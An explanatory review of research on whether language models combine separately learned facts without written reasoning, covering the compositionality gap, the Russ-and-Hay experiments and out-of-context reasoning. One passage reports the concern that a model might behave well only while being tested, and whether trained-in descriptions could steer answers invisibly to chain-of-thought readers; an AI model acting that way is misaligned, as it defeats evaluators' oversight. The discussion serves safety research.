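# Combining separately learned facts: why language models fail silently, succeed when they reason in writing, and what this implies for trained-in knowledge

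## What does it mean to combine two facts without writing anything down?

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training stores many facts in a model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts. A model can usually recall a well-known fact when asked for it directly, but how well it combines two stored facts depends a lot on whether it is allowed to write down the step in between.

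*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it takes two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Each half on its own ("Who performed Imagine?" or "Who is John Lennon's spouse?") is a one-hop question. The bridge entity is Lennon, who appears in both facts but isn't named in the two-hop question.

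Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write the same thing with functions. Let e₁ be the song, r₁ the relation "performer of" and r₂ the relation "spouse of". Then:

- the bridge entity is e₂ = r₁(e₁), which is Lennon;
- the one-hop question asks for r₂(e₂), the spouse of Lennon;
- the two-hop question asks for r₂(r₁(e₁)), the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

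The last two have the same correct answer. All that changes between them is that a description of Lennon stands where his name stood, so if a model gets the first right and the second wrong, the trouble has to do with getting from the description to the name, or with using the name once it is there. For the notation to work, each relation needs a single value, and Yang and colleagues keep to cases where one answer is the only one or clearly the best known. (Plenty of people have performed "Imagine".)

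### Answering at once and answering in writing

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To predict the next token, the network runs all the text so far through a stack of layers in a set order. One such run is called a forward pass. The number of layers is part of the model's design. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32, and some of the largest models have more than a hundred. To produce a longer answer, the system adds the new token to the text and runs the network again.

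Now suppose the model has to answer the Lennon question immediately, so the first word of its reply must be "Yoko". It has to find Lennon and then his spouse inside the network. These steps must happen in sequence, because a later layer cannot send its result back to an earlier one within a pass. This is latent reasoning, which some papers call implicit reasoning and others call "no-CoT" (no chain-of-thought) reasoning.

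The alternative is chain of thought, in which the model writes something like "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it gives the answer. Lennon's name is then part of the text that every later forward pass takes as input. Experimenters usually switch between the two modes with an instruction. Balesni and colleagues ask a model the same question twice, once telling it to work step by step and once telling it to give only the answer. They note that on questions like the "Imagine" one, models frequently fail when they give only the answer and succeed when they work step by step.

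Some recent designs, called looped transformers, run the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Looping gives a model more sequential steps per token, but the model still doesn't write those steps down. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumors linking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to this approach.

### Separate documents, and why researchers invent facts

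Developers train a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from web pages, books, papers and code, and picks up most of its knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to teach a model something new under controlled conditions.

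In both stages, the training text comes in documents, such as an encyclopedia article or a single question with its answer. Suppose one document states that John Lennon performed "Imagine", another states that Lennon married Yoko Ono, and no document contains both facts. Training on the first makes "Lennon" likely to follow "Imagine", and training on the second makes "Ono" likely to follow "Lennon". Neither trains the model to connect "Imagine" with "Ono" directly, so a model that answers the two-hop question correctly must have made that connection through Lennon.

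When a model is asked who the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" is and immediately replies "Yoko Ono", it may have combined two facts, memorized the whole answer, or just learned that "Imagine" and "spouse" tend to appear near that name. The reply looks the same in each case. Many web pages mention the song, Lennon and Ono within a few lines of one another, and some quiz site may contain the exact two-hop question. Checking the training data would in principle show which happened, but Balesni and colleagues point out that it is hard to filter documents reliably across an entire pretraining corpus.

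Some evidence suggests that models reach correct answers by different routes. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, translated the internal states of a small Llama 3 model into words, layer by layer, while it answered two-step questions. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared partway through the layers, as one would expect if the model were taking the steps in turn. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the model gave the right year with no readable sign of the director. The method can miss things, so this doesn't prove that the model answered without identifying the director, but it is a good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of two steps.

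If a model stores the combined fact separately, correcting one of the underlying facts leaves the combined one out of date. Yang and colleagues raise this as a problem for model editing, the practice of changing individual facts in a trained model. An editor who updates the name of a company's head would also have to find every stored fact that depends on it.

Researchers usually avoid the problem of memorization by inventing the facts. Balesni and colleagues wrote a fictional saga in which Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay's birthplace is a city called Showing, and fine-tuned models on those two statements in separate documents. No earlier text linked Russ to Showing, so a model that names Showing as the birthplace of Russ's spouse has either combined the two facts or guessed, and experimenters can calculate how often guessing would succeed. The models learned each fact perfectly but did no better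 than guessing when they had to answer immediately. Researchers call such invented facts synthetic and real-world facts from pretraining natural.

A drawback of inventing facts is that a fact learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may not be stored in the network the way a fact from pretraining is. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues this, blaming the failure on how fine-tuning writes a fact into the model and holding that the reasoning itself is intact. The alternative is to pair natural facts so oddly that nobody is likely to have written the combination down, for instance by asking which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. That makes memorization unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A fair amount of the disagreement in this field arises because some results rely on one kind of test and some on the other.

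### The compositionality gap

A model can miss a two-hop question simply because it lacks one of the facts. If it has an 80% chance of recalling each fact, independently of the others, it will recall both facts for only 64% of two-hop questions, so its score will drop even if it combines facts flawlessly. To measure only how well a model combines facts, researchers need to exclude the questions where it lacks a fact.

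The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both one-hop questions correctly.

For example, a test might have 1,000 two-hop questions. The experimenter first asks the 2,000 one-hop questions behind them, keeps the 600 cases where the model gets both halves right, and excludes the other 400. Of those 600 two-hop questions, the model answers 360 correctly and misses 240. The gap is 240/600, or 40%.

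Dividing the 240 misses by all 1,000 questions gives 24%, but a rate calculated this way falls as a model forgets facts, and a model that knew none would score 0%. Published definitions are sometimes unclear about which denominator to use. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) also uses the term for small models that are trained on two-hop questions about some facts but can't answer such questions about facts they have only seen in isolation.

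Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. They tested the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's main models at the time, on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and found that the models regularly failed to combine facts they could state individually. More surprisingly, the gap did not shrink as models got larger. Larger models did better on both one-hop and two-hop questions, but their one-hop scores rose faster. To extend the example above, suppose a larger model gets both halves right in 800 cases and the two-hop question right in 480 of them. It answers 120 more two-hop questions than the smaller model did, but its gap is 320/800, still 40%.

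For the GPT-3 family, then, scale added facts without making the models any better at joining them, but this 2022 result is best read as applying only to models of that time. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and the largest, with 405 billion, although the improvement tailed off and there was none between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned version of the largest. Their test isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it used bare input-output pairs instead of full questions and mixed factual recall with arithmetic and translation. More recent models have improved further on natural facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions answered immediately, against 9.7% for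 GPT-4.

### Descriptions, demonstrations and out-of-context reasoning

In the examples so far, the second fact has always supplied a name or a place. It can also supply a way of behaving, which is why two-hop questions matter for how AI systems act.

A developer can teach a model to reply in German by training it on many demonstrations, meaning examples of questions with German replies. The developer could instead train it on declarative data, such as sentences stating that a certain chatbot replies in German, with no German replies included. The model then learns a fact about the behavior, but it is an open question whether it adopts the behavior.

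Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, built a test around this difference. They fine-tuned models on separate documents describing made-up chatbots. According to one, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. According to another, a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, using a prompt that mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. To pass, the model had to connect the company to the chatbot and the chatbot to the language, then answer in German. The test has the same structure as the "Imagine" question, with Pangolin as the bridge entity and an action in place of the final name.

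A German reply to that prompt, like the answer "Yoko Ono", can have several causes. If the prompt had included an instruction to use German, the model would only have been following it. If the fine-tuning data had included the same prompt with a German reply, the model could have repeated that reply from memory. Berglund and colleagues wanted to study the third case, in which the German comes from training documents that have no obvious connection with the prompt.

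This is called out-of-context reasoning, which means using information from training documents that is absent from the prompt, without first writing it out. The "context" is the text in front of the model, including whatever the model has written so far. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model reasons out of context if it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", but not if it first writes "1989", because that puts the middle step into the context.

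Nearly everything a language model does draws on training documents, so the definition has to require a non-trivial connection to those documents. Berglund and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous version of this requirement. Evans adds that some of the reasoning may happen during training rather than in the forward pass, as when a model trained on many scattered facts picks up the pattern behind them and can later describe it.

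Berglund and colleagues worried that a model might behave well just while it was being tested, by drawing on papers and web pages in its training data that describe how developers test AI systems. They barred the models from writing out any reasoning, because a model that had to write down such a plan would be much easier to catch.

If stored facts combine only when a model writes out the step between them, does knowledge taught by description act mainly through written reasoning? A description usually needs combining with something else before it can change what a model does. For example, a model trained on articles about how a certain company's assistant behaves has to connect that assistant with itself, and then connect the behavior with the request at hand. If those connections required writing, a person reading the chain of thought would see most of the articles' effect. Otherwise, trained-in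 descriptions could steer a model's answers without leaving any sign in what it wrote. Two-hop failures may not be enough to show that the effect would be visible, for two reasons. The Gemini 3 Pro score suggests that some facts do combine silently. A description might also change behavior without any two-step lookup at the moment of answering, if training had already combined the facts.

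## What happens when two invented facts are learned from separate documents?

The story of Russ, Hay and the city of Showing comes from the first experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets like it, each with a person, their spouse, and the city where the spouse was born. The names are strange because the team chose words that Llama 3 treats as a single token. Every correct answer to a two-hop question is therefore one token long, which makes it easy to measure the probability the model assigned to it.

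For each triplet they wrote four kinds of question, with answers:

- the first one-hop question, asking who Russ is married to (Hay);
- the second one-hop question, asking where Hay was born (Showing);
- the two-hop question, asking where Russ's spouse was born, with an answer that names Hay on the way to Showing;
- the same two-hop question with the bare answer "Showing".

They then used templates to produce 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. Earlier work had suggested that a model fine-tuned on varied wordings is more likely to learn the fact itself than to memorize one sentence.

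The team split the triplets into two groups. The training data included all four kinds of question for the 450 "demonstrated" triplets, but only the one-hop questions for the 243 "undemonstrated" triplets. The team kept the two-hop questions about the undemonstrated triplets for the test. Each question and its answer formed a separate training document, so for these 243 triplets no document linked the first person to the city.

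| | One-hop questions | Two-hop, reasoning written out | Two-hop, answered at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated (450 triplets) | 27,000 training pairs | 13,500 training pairs | 13,500 training pairs |
| Undemonstrated (243 triplets) | 14,580 training pairs | test only | test only |

That makes 68,580 training pairs in total.

The experiment trains models on some two-hop answers, even though it tests whether they can work such answers out, because a failure after training only on one-hop facts would be hard to interpret. The model might have failed because nothing in training had ever rewarded it for chaining facts of this kind. The demonstrated set gives the model 450 examples of the skill, and any general method it learns from them should carry over to the other 243 triplets.

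It is less clear how strongly the demonstrations push a model towards a general method, since the model could instead memorize 450 extra answers. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work on small models in which the balance between one-hop and two-hop facts decided whether a model memorized or generalized. They kept that balance fixed, with each bridge entity appearing in two one-hop facts and at most one two-hop fact, and they accept that this may have been too little pressure to generalize.

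### Four models, one pattern

The team fine-tuned four models for one pass through this data: Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. At test time, each prompt began with 20 worked examples from the training set to make the format clear.

All four models did very well on the one-hop questions. They also did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the reasoning, but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports zero accuracy for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs.

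The team tested one-hop recall with questions the models had trained on, so a model could answer them correctly by repeating memorized strings. The score with written reasoning is better evidence that the models had learned the facts properly, because a model had to produce both facts in response to a question it had never seen about that triplet.

For immediate answers, the team allowed Llama and Qwen to output only cities that were valid answers in the test, so neither model could fail by refusing or rambling. If every triplet has its own city, a random guess is correct about once in 243 tries, or 0.4% of the time. The team also gave no credit for replies that contained the spouse's name, because that would have been a short chain of thought.

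### Comparing correct answers with shuffled ones

Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so a model that had partly worked out the answer would score the same as one that was guessing blindly. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, a model gave the correct city, Showing, a probability of 3% and another city 4%. It would get the question wrong, but 3% is about seven times chance, which would be evidence that the two facts had started to combine.

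Balesni and colleagues looked for this kind of partial knowledge by measuring the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. For a one-token answer, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7, 3% gives 3.5, and one in 243 gives 5.5.

A loss means little without something to compare it with, so the researchers computed it twice, first with the correct answers and then with the answers shuffled among the test questions. After shuffling, the question about Russ's spouse might be paired with the birthplace of someone else's spouse. The shuffled answers are still cities from the right list, so a model that has only learned to name a city from that list will assign them the same probability as the correct ones. A model that has connected Russ to Showing even slightly will have a lower loss on the correct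 answers than on the shuffled ones.

The two losses were nearly identical throughout training. In the plots for Llama 3 8B, both sit in the region of 5.4 to 6.4, which corresponds to a probability of somewhere between 0.2% and 0.5% for the right city. That is about what one would expect from a model that had learned which words are cities in this saga and nothing more. (If all 693 cities are different, guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 6.5.)

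The comparison would probably also have detected a model that combined the facts for only a few triplets. If Llama had been nearly certain of the right answer on 12 of the 243 questions and guessed on the rest, its average loss would have fallen by more than a quarter of a point. That drop would be easy to see on a scale that spans about one point.

So the failure looks complete in the model's output. The network might still identify Hay internally without using that to produce its answer, since the loss measures only the final prediction. The comparison also covers only Llama and Qwen, because the team could not compute the loss on answers of their choosing for OpenAI's models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they had only accuracy, which could miss partial knowledge.

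In the earlier version of the paper, the authors took this result to suggest that language models lack any general ability to do two-hop reasoning silently, and called the failure the two-hop curse. They later dropped that broad conclusion because models did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same document, or when one of the two came from pretraining. The narrower result, for two invented facts in separate documents, still stands, and the team's attempts to fix the failure by intervening on the network did not work.

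### Written reasoning needed examples too

An appendix reports tests in which the team removed parts of the training data for Llama 3 8B. In one variant, they left out the two-hop answers with written reasoning but kept the immediate ones. In another, they left out all two-hop answers and trained the model only on one-hop facts.

In both variants, the model recalled one-hop facts about as well as before. Its immediate two-hop answers stayed at chance with every mixture, so the 450 demonstrations of answering immediately did not measurably help. More surprisingly, the model got much worse at answering with written reasoning when its training included no examples of such reasoning.

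Reasoning in writing doesn't always let a model combine two new facts that it can't combine silently. Llama 3 8B could already reason step by step before the experiment, but after fine-tuning on short answers alone, it was much less able to reason this way about the new facts. The fine-tuning may have taught it to answer briefly, though the ablation doesn't test this. The good scores with written reasoning come from models that had seen it demonstrated on the same kind of question, and a model that learned its facts some other way might do worse.

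### GPT-4o's odd score

GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when both could write out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this unexpected result comes more from OpenAI's fine-tuning service than from the model itself.

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) provides decent support for this. It used the same service to teach the same releases of both models facts about 25 invented people, such as their weight, job and favorite color. Both learned to answer the training questions, GPT-4o-mini perfectly and GPT-4o 91% of the time. On reworded questions, GPT-4o-mini still got 89% right, but GPT-4o fell to 19% because it had mostly learned responses to particular wordings. Wu and colleagues trained on only one wording of each question, so the 30 paraphrases in the Russ and Hay experiment should have helped, but perhaps not enough to close the gap.

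They also tried questions that need two of the invented facts, such as which of two people is heavier. Fine-tuning made little difference. GPT-4o rose from 34% to 39%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 37% to 30%. This is consistent with the two-hop failure, but I would not rely on it, because the models improved hardly more on questions that needed only one fact, such as whether a certain person weighs over 150 pounds.

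### Is fine-tuning to blame?

All of this evidence comes from facts that models learned in fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues give two reasons to think the results carry over to facts from pretraining. First, the models could use the new facts when they reasoned in writing, so the facts were not stored as mere strings. The second reason is an analogy with the reversal curse, a related failure in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that run from B to A, and which occurs in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Shi does attribute the failure to fine-tuning, but tested a new fact combined with a known one, which leaves open what happens when both are new.

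In June 2026, another group of researchers tested the worry directly by pretraining models on invented facts. They made up 100,000 people and gave each six attributes (birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work) and links to two other invented people, a friend and an enemy. In the baseline version, they pretrained models from scratch on biographies that stated these facts one at a time. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

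The researchers divided the population into two halves of 50,000, keeping each person in the same half as their friends and enemies. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people in the first half, including 600,000 two-hop questions. Then they tested the models on the second half, whose facts had appeared only in the biographies.

The models correctly answered about 97% of one-hop questions about these people, but about 1% of two-hop questions. If they combined facts flawlessly, that level of recall would give about 94% on two-hop questions. For people in the first half, recall was lower for some attributes, at 86% for friends and 92% for birthdays, but even those figures would predict a two-hop score near 79%.

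Larger models did no better. The researchers went from 124 million parameters to 774 million, and two-hop accuracy stayed near zero.

The fine-tuning in this experiment taught two-hop reasoning only weakly, though. It adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the baseline model got just 1% of the two-hop questions right even among those it was training on. When the researchers let fine-tuning change the whole network, the model reached 99% on two-hop questions in the first half of the population, but its one-hop accuracy on the second half fell to 1% because the training had overwritten the facts about those people. Putting two-hop statements into pretraining is a fairer test of whether examples help. The researchers tried nine kinds of added text, and none helped with people whom the added text left out.

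In this experiment, the facts were in the training data from the start, and the models trained until they could recall nearly all of them. The failure therefore doesn't depend on facts being added late, in a short burst of training on a finished model.

This result doesn't show that facts from ordinary pretraining behave the same way. The baseline biographies contained about 60 million distinct tokens, and the models trained on them roughly 650 times. Real people prominent enough for a model to remember appear in news stories, interviews, lists and arguments, often as a step toward some other fact, whereas the invented people appeared in a few stock sentences. In that respect, this pretraining is more like the fine-tuning in the Russ and Hay experiment than the training of a commercial model.

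### How much can small models show?

The other limitation is model size. The largest model in the pretraining experiment has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, and there is some evidence that models this small would struggle with two-hop questions regardless of how they had stored the facts.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. In seven short sentences, the model is given three people's birth years, told that three other people were born in the same years, and asked for one of the missing years. Guessing scores 33.3%. After general-purpose pretraining on a trillion tokens, the best models with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. If this is hard for a model with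 8 billion parameters, we learn little from one with 774 million failing at a version that also requires recall.

Small models, however, can learn to combine two facts when their training is designed for it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on symbolic facts and two-hop combinations of some of them. The network could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second step in some training example. Its accuracy was perfect when both facts came from the pool used to build those examples, but improved only partly when the first fact came from outside it. When the network had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance even with longer training. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar result for a standard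 transformer trained to predict every token, as language models are. It answered almost no questions whose bridge entity, the one linking the two facts, was missing from the two-hop training examples.

The 243 undemonstrated triplets are in this position, since Hay's birthplace never served as a second step in training. So the small models seem to reproduce the failure seen in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, since an eight-layer network can manage two steps under the right conditions. It is harder to say whether much larger models would also fail, because the strongest model taught two invented facts in these experiments was GPT-4o, and its fine-tuning seems to have worked badly.

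## When do models combine new facts without written reasoning?

Models fail completely when they must combine two invented facts from separate documents without written reasoning, but several changes to the setup produce correct answers. Models may reach some of those answers without combining the facts, so each case needs to be checked for other explanations.

### Both facts in one training document

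Balesni and colleagues repeated the Russ and Hay experiment, changing only how the facts were grouped: they always put the two one-hop facts about a triplet in the same document instead of giving each its own. A typical document is a request to hear about Russ, followed by the reply "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama 3 8B, which had scored zero with separate documents, now answered some of the unseen two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning.

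The team kept the two sentences in that order because of the reversal curse. In the first version of the paper, Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space but can't automatically say who the first woman in space was. Training teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones, so the sentence makes "first woman in space" more likely after "Tereshkova" but doesn't help the model predict the name from the description. If a document gave Hay's birthplace before it mentioned Russ, the model would learn to predict Russ from Showing, but the answer to the test question is Showing.

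The paper's tentative explanation for the success relies on the same point. When the model trains on the word "Showing", "Russ" appears earlier in the text, so training can strengthen a direct link from "Russ" to "Showing". When the facts are in separate documents, the model learns to predict only "Hay" from "Russ".

If this explanation is right, it's doubtful that the model is reasoning. Each triplet contains only one city, so a model that has just learned to associate Russ with Showing will give the right birthplace for his spouse without using Hay. Researchers could check this by giving Russ his own birthplace in the same document, or by teaching the model a new birthplace for Hay afterwards and seeing whether the two-hop answer changes. Without such a test, the result shows only that seeing the facts together lets the model give the right answer, not that the model takes two steps to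 reach it.

The team tested what happens when other text separates the two facts. Sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips made little difference, but facts about other couples lowered accuracy. Accuracy stayed above chance with three other triplets mixed in and fell to chance with ten. Even then, the loss was lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones, so the model still gave the right city slightly higher probability.

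A direct link between Russ and Showing would behave much like this. Heights and climbing trips add no rival cities, whereas ten extra triplets put eleven cities after Russ's name, only one of which is the right answer. The extra cities might also interfere with a two-step process, though, so the distractors don't show which of the two the model uses.

### Both facts in the prompt

In another test, Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. Each prompt contained the relevant triplet and ten others, with the facts in random order. The model again answered some two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning.

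This is better evidence of combining, because training had never linked these names to one another. The prompt listed eleven cities in random order, so the model had to use Hay to pick the right one. But it did not have to recall anything, because both facts were in the prompt. Attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on earlier words while it processes a later one, can cover both facts at once, and the authors suggest that this makes them easier to combine. The reversal curse is also less of an obstacle, because the model can draw on both sentences when it reaches the question, even if Hay's birthplace comes before Hay's marriage.

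Recent models can combine two or three new facts very well without written reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with their written reasoning switched off. The researchers took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, gave every person and place an invented name, and mixed in 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families were right every time with two facts and at least 94% of the time with three, but the best of them managed only 29% with six. When the same models had to recall the real facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of questions that combined two facts, even though they knew every fact involved.

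So much of the difficulty seems to come from having to retrieve the facts from the model's parameters. But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. In *Physics of Language Models*, models with 8 billion parameters did only modestly better than guessing even with the facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave their models a list of the connections in random networks of 50 to 60 labeled points. The models could nearly always name a point directly connected to a starting point, but they could name one exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task may be harder than the one with people and places. A person has only one birthplace, but a point can have several neighbors, and the model has to rule out any point reached in two steps that is also directly connected to the start.

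### One invented fact and one real one

The strongest evidence that models can combine facts from memory without written reasoning comes from tests that join a new fact to one the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things. One dataset gave people favorite programming languages, so a model might learn that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite is Scala. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time, then asked questions about the real thing without naming it, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. The fine-tuning data never mentions Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model must recall that fact from pretraining.

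Averaged over 63 types of question, the results were:

- more than 99% on the invented facts;
- about 65% on the real facts;
- about 20% on the two-hop questions, answered at once.

If Llama recalls the two facts independently, it should recall both for about 64% of the questions (0.99 × 0.65). It answers 20% correctly, which is about 31% of that number (0.20/0.64) and implies a compositionality gap of roughly 69%. This is a rough estimate because it multiplies averages over very different datasets, and some of the 20% will be lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers.

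The loss on correct answers was well below the loss on shuffled ones, so luck doesn't explain the whole result. For invented facts from separate documents, the two losses had been nearly identical. Memorization can't explain the result either, because no earlier text mentions Nadia. Her surname might hint at some answers (Virtanen is a common name in Finland, and in one of the paper's examples she was born there), but it gives no clue to Scala. In preliminary experiments, the authors found that learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing did not account for the contrast with two invented facts. They say the result surprised them and that they can't explain it.

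In all 17 datasets, the invented fact supplies the first step of the reasoning and the real fact supplies the second. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), whose setup Balesni and colleagues borrowed, had tested both orders on the model OLMo-7b. In the dataset where the new fact was the first step, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then had to say what language people speak in John Doe's city. In the dataset where it was the second step, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

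Feng and colleagues measured success by ranking the possible answers by the probability the model gave them. A rank of 0 means the correct answer came first. Without fine-tuning, the correct answer's average rank was between 9 and 10, about what random guessing among 20 options would give. They also repeated the fine-tuning with some of the network's 32 layers fixed, so that the model could store the new facts only in the others.

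| Layers that fine-tuning could change | Average rank, new fact as first step | Average rank, new fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Only the last 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first 24 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| None | 9.3 | 9.5 |

OLMo could use a new fact in either position, but this depended on where in the network the fact was stored. When training could change only the last eight layers, the model still learned perfectly that John Doe lives in Tokyo, but by the time it retrieved "Tokyo", few layers were left to look up the language. This is what one would expect if the model was taking the two steps in order within a single forward pass.

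The success is somewhat fragile. Feng and colleagues often saw it only at certain learning rates (how much each training step changes the model), and they concentrated on the rates where it appeared most reliably. Ranking set options is also an easier test than answering freely. Both of their datasets link people to cities, so Balesni and colleagues tried 17 kinds of fact.

The temple result conflicts with a simple reading of the experiments on small models. Zhang and colleagues found that their eight-layer network could use a fact as a second step only if that fact had already served as a second step in training. The statement about Tokyo's new mayor never had, yet OLMo could often use it that way. This is likely because OLMo's pretraining data included plenty of other text that required looking up a fact about a city identified from a description.

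Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to combine facts when it reads a consequence of something it already knows. Suppose a model has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and then reads that people in this person's city speak Japanese. It can memorize the new sentence, or it can learn to work it out from the stored fact, which gives it a method that also works for other facts. If it reads the consequence first, it has no stored fact to work from.

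To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on many such pairs, with all the facts first, all the consequences first, or everything shuffled. The models learned the training sentences equally well in each case. The researchers then taught them "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the matching "wug" sentences. Models trained with the facts first or with everything shuffled did much better than those trained with the consequences first. The consequences-first models still improved a little, which the theory doesn't explain.

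To isolate the learned method, they also recorded how the model's parameters changed while it learned the consequences, then added that change to a copy of the model that had learned different facts about the same people. The copy had not been trained on any consequences of its own facts, but the average rank of the correct ones improved from 9.1 to 1.1. Adding a similar change from a model that had learned only the consequences improved the average rank to 8.4 at best. So at least part of what these models learned was a reusable way of getting from one fact to another.

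A model's ability to recall a fact may not reliably predict whether it can build on that fact in this way. Balesni and colleagues found that accuracy varied a lot between categories of question. Mehri and Schütze (2026) offer a possible reason in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They replaced the answers to known questions with arbitrary labels, so that every place in Europe went with "crab" and every place in Asia with "zebra". They then taught models the labels for some places and tested them on others. A model taught that Paris goes with "crab" could extend this to Munich only by using what it knew about continents.

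Models extended the pattern to new cases well for some kinds of facts and badly for others that they recalled just as accurately. The best predictor of success was whether a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's internal state as it processed the word "Paris". Across 70 kinds of facts, this measure's correlation with success was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the eleven models. It remains to be tested whether the measure also predicts which two-hop questions a model gets right, since answering them is a different task from extending a pattern.

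### Training text that already combines the facts

Another option is to show the model combined facts in pretraining. The pretraining experiment on 100,000 invented people comes from Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Besides the plain biographies, they tried nine kinds of added text, which covered only half of the population. Some of it took the form of ordinary sentences and some of it "triples", a bare notation that lists a person, a relation and a value. The added text also differed in whether it named the bridge entity:

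- "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" leaves the friend unnamed;
- "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" names her.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the people covered by the added text. The table shows how often each model then correctly answered two-hop questions about the remaining quarter and about the people the added text left out.

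| Added text | Two-hop accuracy, people covered | Two-hop accuracy, people left out |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop facts again, as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Friend or enemy unnamed, sentences | 54% | 1% |
| Friend or enemy named, sentences | 2% | 2% |
| Unnamed, triples | 71% | 1% |
| Named, triples | 2% | 2% |
| Named and unnamed, triples | 69% | 1% |
| Named and unnamed, sentences | 68% | 1% |
| Named and unnamed, sentences and triples | 76% | 1% |
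| All of these | 71% | 1% |

One-hop recall can explain the scores of 54% to 76%, because the text that leaves the friend unnamed already contains the answer. A model that has read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford can answer the question about the friend's birthplace by recalling that sentence, without combining it with another fact.

Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. If the models had learned to go from a person to the friend and from the friend to the birthplace, they should have been able to answer at least some three-hop questions, but they stayed at 1% or 2% on those, even for covered people. A breakdown by type of fact also shows that, with the mixture that gave the best two-hop score, the model could name a covered person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. If it had to identify the friend or enemy first, it should have scored no more than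 about 60% on the two-hop questions, but it scored 76%. (The paper also gives an overall one-hop score of 99% for this mixture, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown.) Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text taught associations about particular people instead of a general method.

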